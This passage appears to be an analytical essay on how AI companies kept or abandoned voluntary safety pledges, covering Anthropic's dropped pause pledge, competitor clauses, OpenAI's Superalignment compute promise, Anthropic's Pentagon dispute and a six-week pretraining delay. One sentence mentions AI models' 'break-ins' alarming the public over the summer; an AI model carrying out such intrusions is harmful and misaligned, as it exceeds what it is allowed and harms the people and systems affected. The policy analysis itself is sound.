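Under the old policy, this threshold would probably have been the first expensive test of the pause pledge. Williams and Freund write that version 3.0 kept the definition Anthropic used for its highest research threshold, although the company has since revised it. Karnofsky writes that people generally understood that threshold to require protection against state-backed thieves, which he thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without pausing. If the pledge had still been in force in November, the company would likely have had to pause, use its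 escape clause or argue that it had not reached the threshold.

Anthropic dropped the pledge less than nine months before that point. The timing equally supports Karnofsky's view that the problem was close and the critics' view that the pledge disappeared just before it would have mattered.

The current policy requires less at this threshold. Anthropic has to pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of its critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, and examine Claude's behavior systematically. It doesn't have to delay a model unless one of the policy's conditions about competitors applies.

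### Competitor clauses

Those conditions are in an appendix to version 3.4. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches them. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

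Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's new policy reverses the arrangement in its 2024 policy, which started from strict safeguards and let the company relax them if rivals were reckless. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and tightens them if it is clearly ahead or its rivals are careful.

The difference matters most when nobody knows what the rivals are doing. In that case, Anthropic would have stayed strict under the old rule, but it need not delay under the new one. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the conditions apply. The conditions are also hard to meet. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a safe lead will be rare. If five competitors each had an independent 80% chance (an invented figure) of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five did would be about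 33%.

Other companies have clauses with a similar effect. The table describes the versions that they published in 2025.

| Framework | How other companies' conduct can relax the requirements |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Google's use of its own safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
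| Meta, February 2025 | The highest risk level applies only if Meta's model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that other models already create may not count |

OpenAI's clause has the best protections against abuse. Before using it, the company must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. But OpenAI makes all of these judgments itself, and no framework in the table gives an outside auditor the final decision.

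Clauses that release a company from its safety promises when a competitor is reckless have some merit, because the world may be no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one takes its place. But if every company reasons this way, each can use the others as a justification, and one reckless developer can release them all. The promises then stop applying in a fierce race, which is the situation that safety frameworks were meant for.

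### The Safety Index finding

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pause pledges. The institute's researchers collect evidence from company documents, news reports and other public sources, and send companies a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then grades each company on several subjects.

In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Earlier panels included Stuart Russell and David Krueger, two computer scientists who have warned that AI could cause human extinction. People with these views might give lower grades than other experts would.

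The panel's views matter less for this finding than for the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new frameworks. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, would have stopped the company from developing a model further if its risk stayed at the highest level after safeguards. The 2025 version added the clause about rivals. Deciding whether a change "weakened" or "voided" a pledge still takes some judgment, and a more sympathetic panel might have said that some companies had replaced unrealistic promises with more honest ones.

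The four companies had different reasons for making their pledges. Anthropic wrote its policy unprompted. Meta published its framework close to the deadline governments set in Seoul, so official pressure probably played a larger part. Both pledges had weakened by mid-2026. A shared cause such as competition would explain this, though the companies may also have copied one another. Anthropic broadened its escape clause in October 2024, before Google and OpenAI added theirs.

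### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It created a team called Superalignment to do the work, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. No official or protester had asked for such a share. The promise also benefited OpenAI commercially from the start by helping it recruit researchers who cared about the problem.

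OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team was smaller than it sounded because it covered 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, not 20% of its future computing power. In a hypothetical example where OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the team would get 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If OpenAI used 400 units in a later year, the team's share of that year's total would be just over 1%.

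OpenAI apparently didn't provide even that. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it close to the promised allocation. The company had never made clear how it would calculate the 20%. Sutskever and Leike left that month. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team about ten months after announcing it.

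The people at OpenAI who believed most in this promise did not control the resources needed to keep it. Sutskever lost much of his influence after joining the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Nobody outside OpenAI could see how the company divided its computing power, so it could neglect the promise for months without announcing any change. When Anthropic weakened its pause pledge, by contrast, outsiders could see the change that day.

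### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In the same week that it dropped the pause pledge, Anthropic kept, at considerable expense, its rules against using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human control. It had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree.

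Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with defense contractors as well as with the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case, so Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts. Both rulings were preliminary, so neither settled whether the government may blacklist a company for keeping such limits.

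Anthropic's refusal is some of the best evidence that conviction can preserve a commitment, because officials were pressing the company to abandon it. Anthropic could have avoided the dispute by changing a few words in a contract. The refusal also had commercial benefits, as many employees and customers approved and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart that weekend. But Anthropic couldn't have counted on those benefits when it refused, and the risk to its business was serious.

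The limits were also narrow. Anthropic allowed many other military and intelligence uses. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current AI was not reliable enough, so he could lift that limit for more reliable models without contradicting himself.

The same executives were in charge of both decisions, so a difference in sincerity probably does not explain why Anthropic kept these limits and dropped the pause pledge. Keeping the limits was likely to lose the company a $200 million contract, which is much less serious than falling years behind, the likely result of keeping the pledge. The limits were also clearer, because a company can usually tell more easily whether it has agreed to mass surveillance than whether its model has doubled the pace of research.

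AI companies' voluntary pledges serve different purposes. A company that refuses to help with surveillance avoids doing something it thinks is wrong, even if a rival takes the contract. A pause in AI development is meant to make the world safer, but it may not if rivals continue. A sincere company therefore has a better argument for dropping a pause pledge than for dropping a moral limit. This difference doesn't fully explain which pledges companies drop, because Google cited international competition when it dropped its promise not to build weapons.

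### The November 2026 delay

Nine months after giving up the pledge that might have required a delay, Anthropic decided to delay its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage of Amodei's essay. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it follows human intentions and values. The old policy had addressed much the same concerns.

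The delay looks like a large competitive sacrifice. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival (a hypothetical figure), it would be giving up half its lead. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan. A transfer on that scale would be hard to fake because the employees would know.

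Johnson adds that Anthropic had recently held back some product launches because its systems for detecting misuse weren't good enough, and had limited its staff's use of one model while it improved monitoring. These steps and the pause in some training that summer suggest the November decision was part of a pattern.

Anthropic was under a good deal of pressure, though, and had plenty of reasons to look careful. Besides the protest and the coalition's statement, several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke at the protest. Voters angry about AI had just helped Democrats win Congress, and the new majority had promised to regulate the industry. OpenAI had already paused some of its training twice since the summer.

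The timing makes it somewhat less likely that the protest caused the delay. Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after the protest, and a company would probably need longer to reschedule its largest training run and reassign more than 100 people. Amodei had also called for slower development in September, before the stock-market listing. But criticism had been growing for months by then, and the models' break-ins had alarmed the public over the summer. The essay doesn't give the date of the decision.

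A six-week delay to one model falls far short of the ban on recursive self-improvement that the protesters wanted. Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait is nearer to it, but that is only about a sixth to a quarter of the perhaps 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. This gap is consistent with the company's argument that one company can't safely stop alone. We would also expect it if the company were trying to satisfy its critics by doing as little as possible.

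Business interest is harder to rule out. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would use its computers for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic is also a listed company, so it risks lawsuits if it misleads shareholders about something this important. Its share price rose, which suggests investors didn't expect the delay to do much harm, but many other things can move a newly listed stock.

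Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits Anthropic with sometimes doing the right thing against its own interests, but considers its standard of safety badly inadequate. He adds that circumstances outsiders can't see sometimes force the company to act as it does. That caution applies here because Anthropic's account of its motives comes almost entirely from Amodei.

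Conviction probably explains much of Anthropic's decision to delay, while pressure may have influenced the delay's timing, its length and how prominently the company announced it. The staff transfers and the earlier delays are the strongest evidence for this. The delay is still a weaker test than the old pledge would have been, because Anthropic chose a length it could manage and can resume whenever it likes.

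Amodei has said that Anthropic could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would reveal more about the company's commitment than the original six weeks, particularly if OpenAI and Google were training larger models in the meantime. If Anthropic resumes on schedule, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the safeguards were ready or the company had waited as long as it was willing to. METR's staff inside the company may be able to tell.
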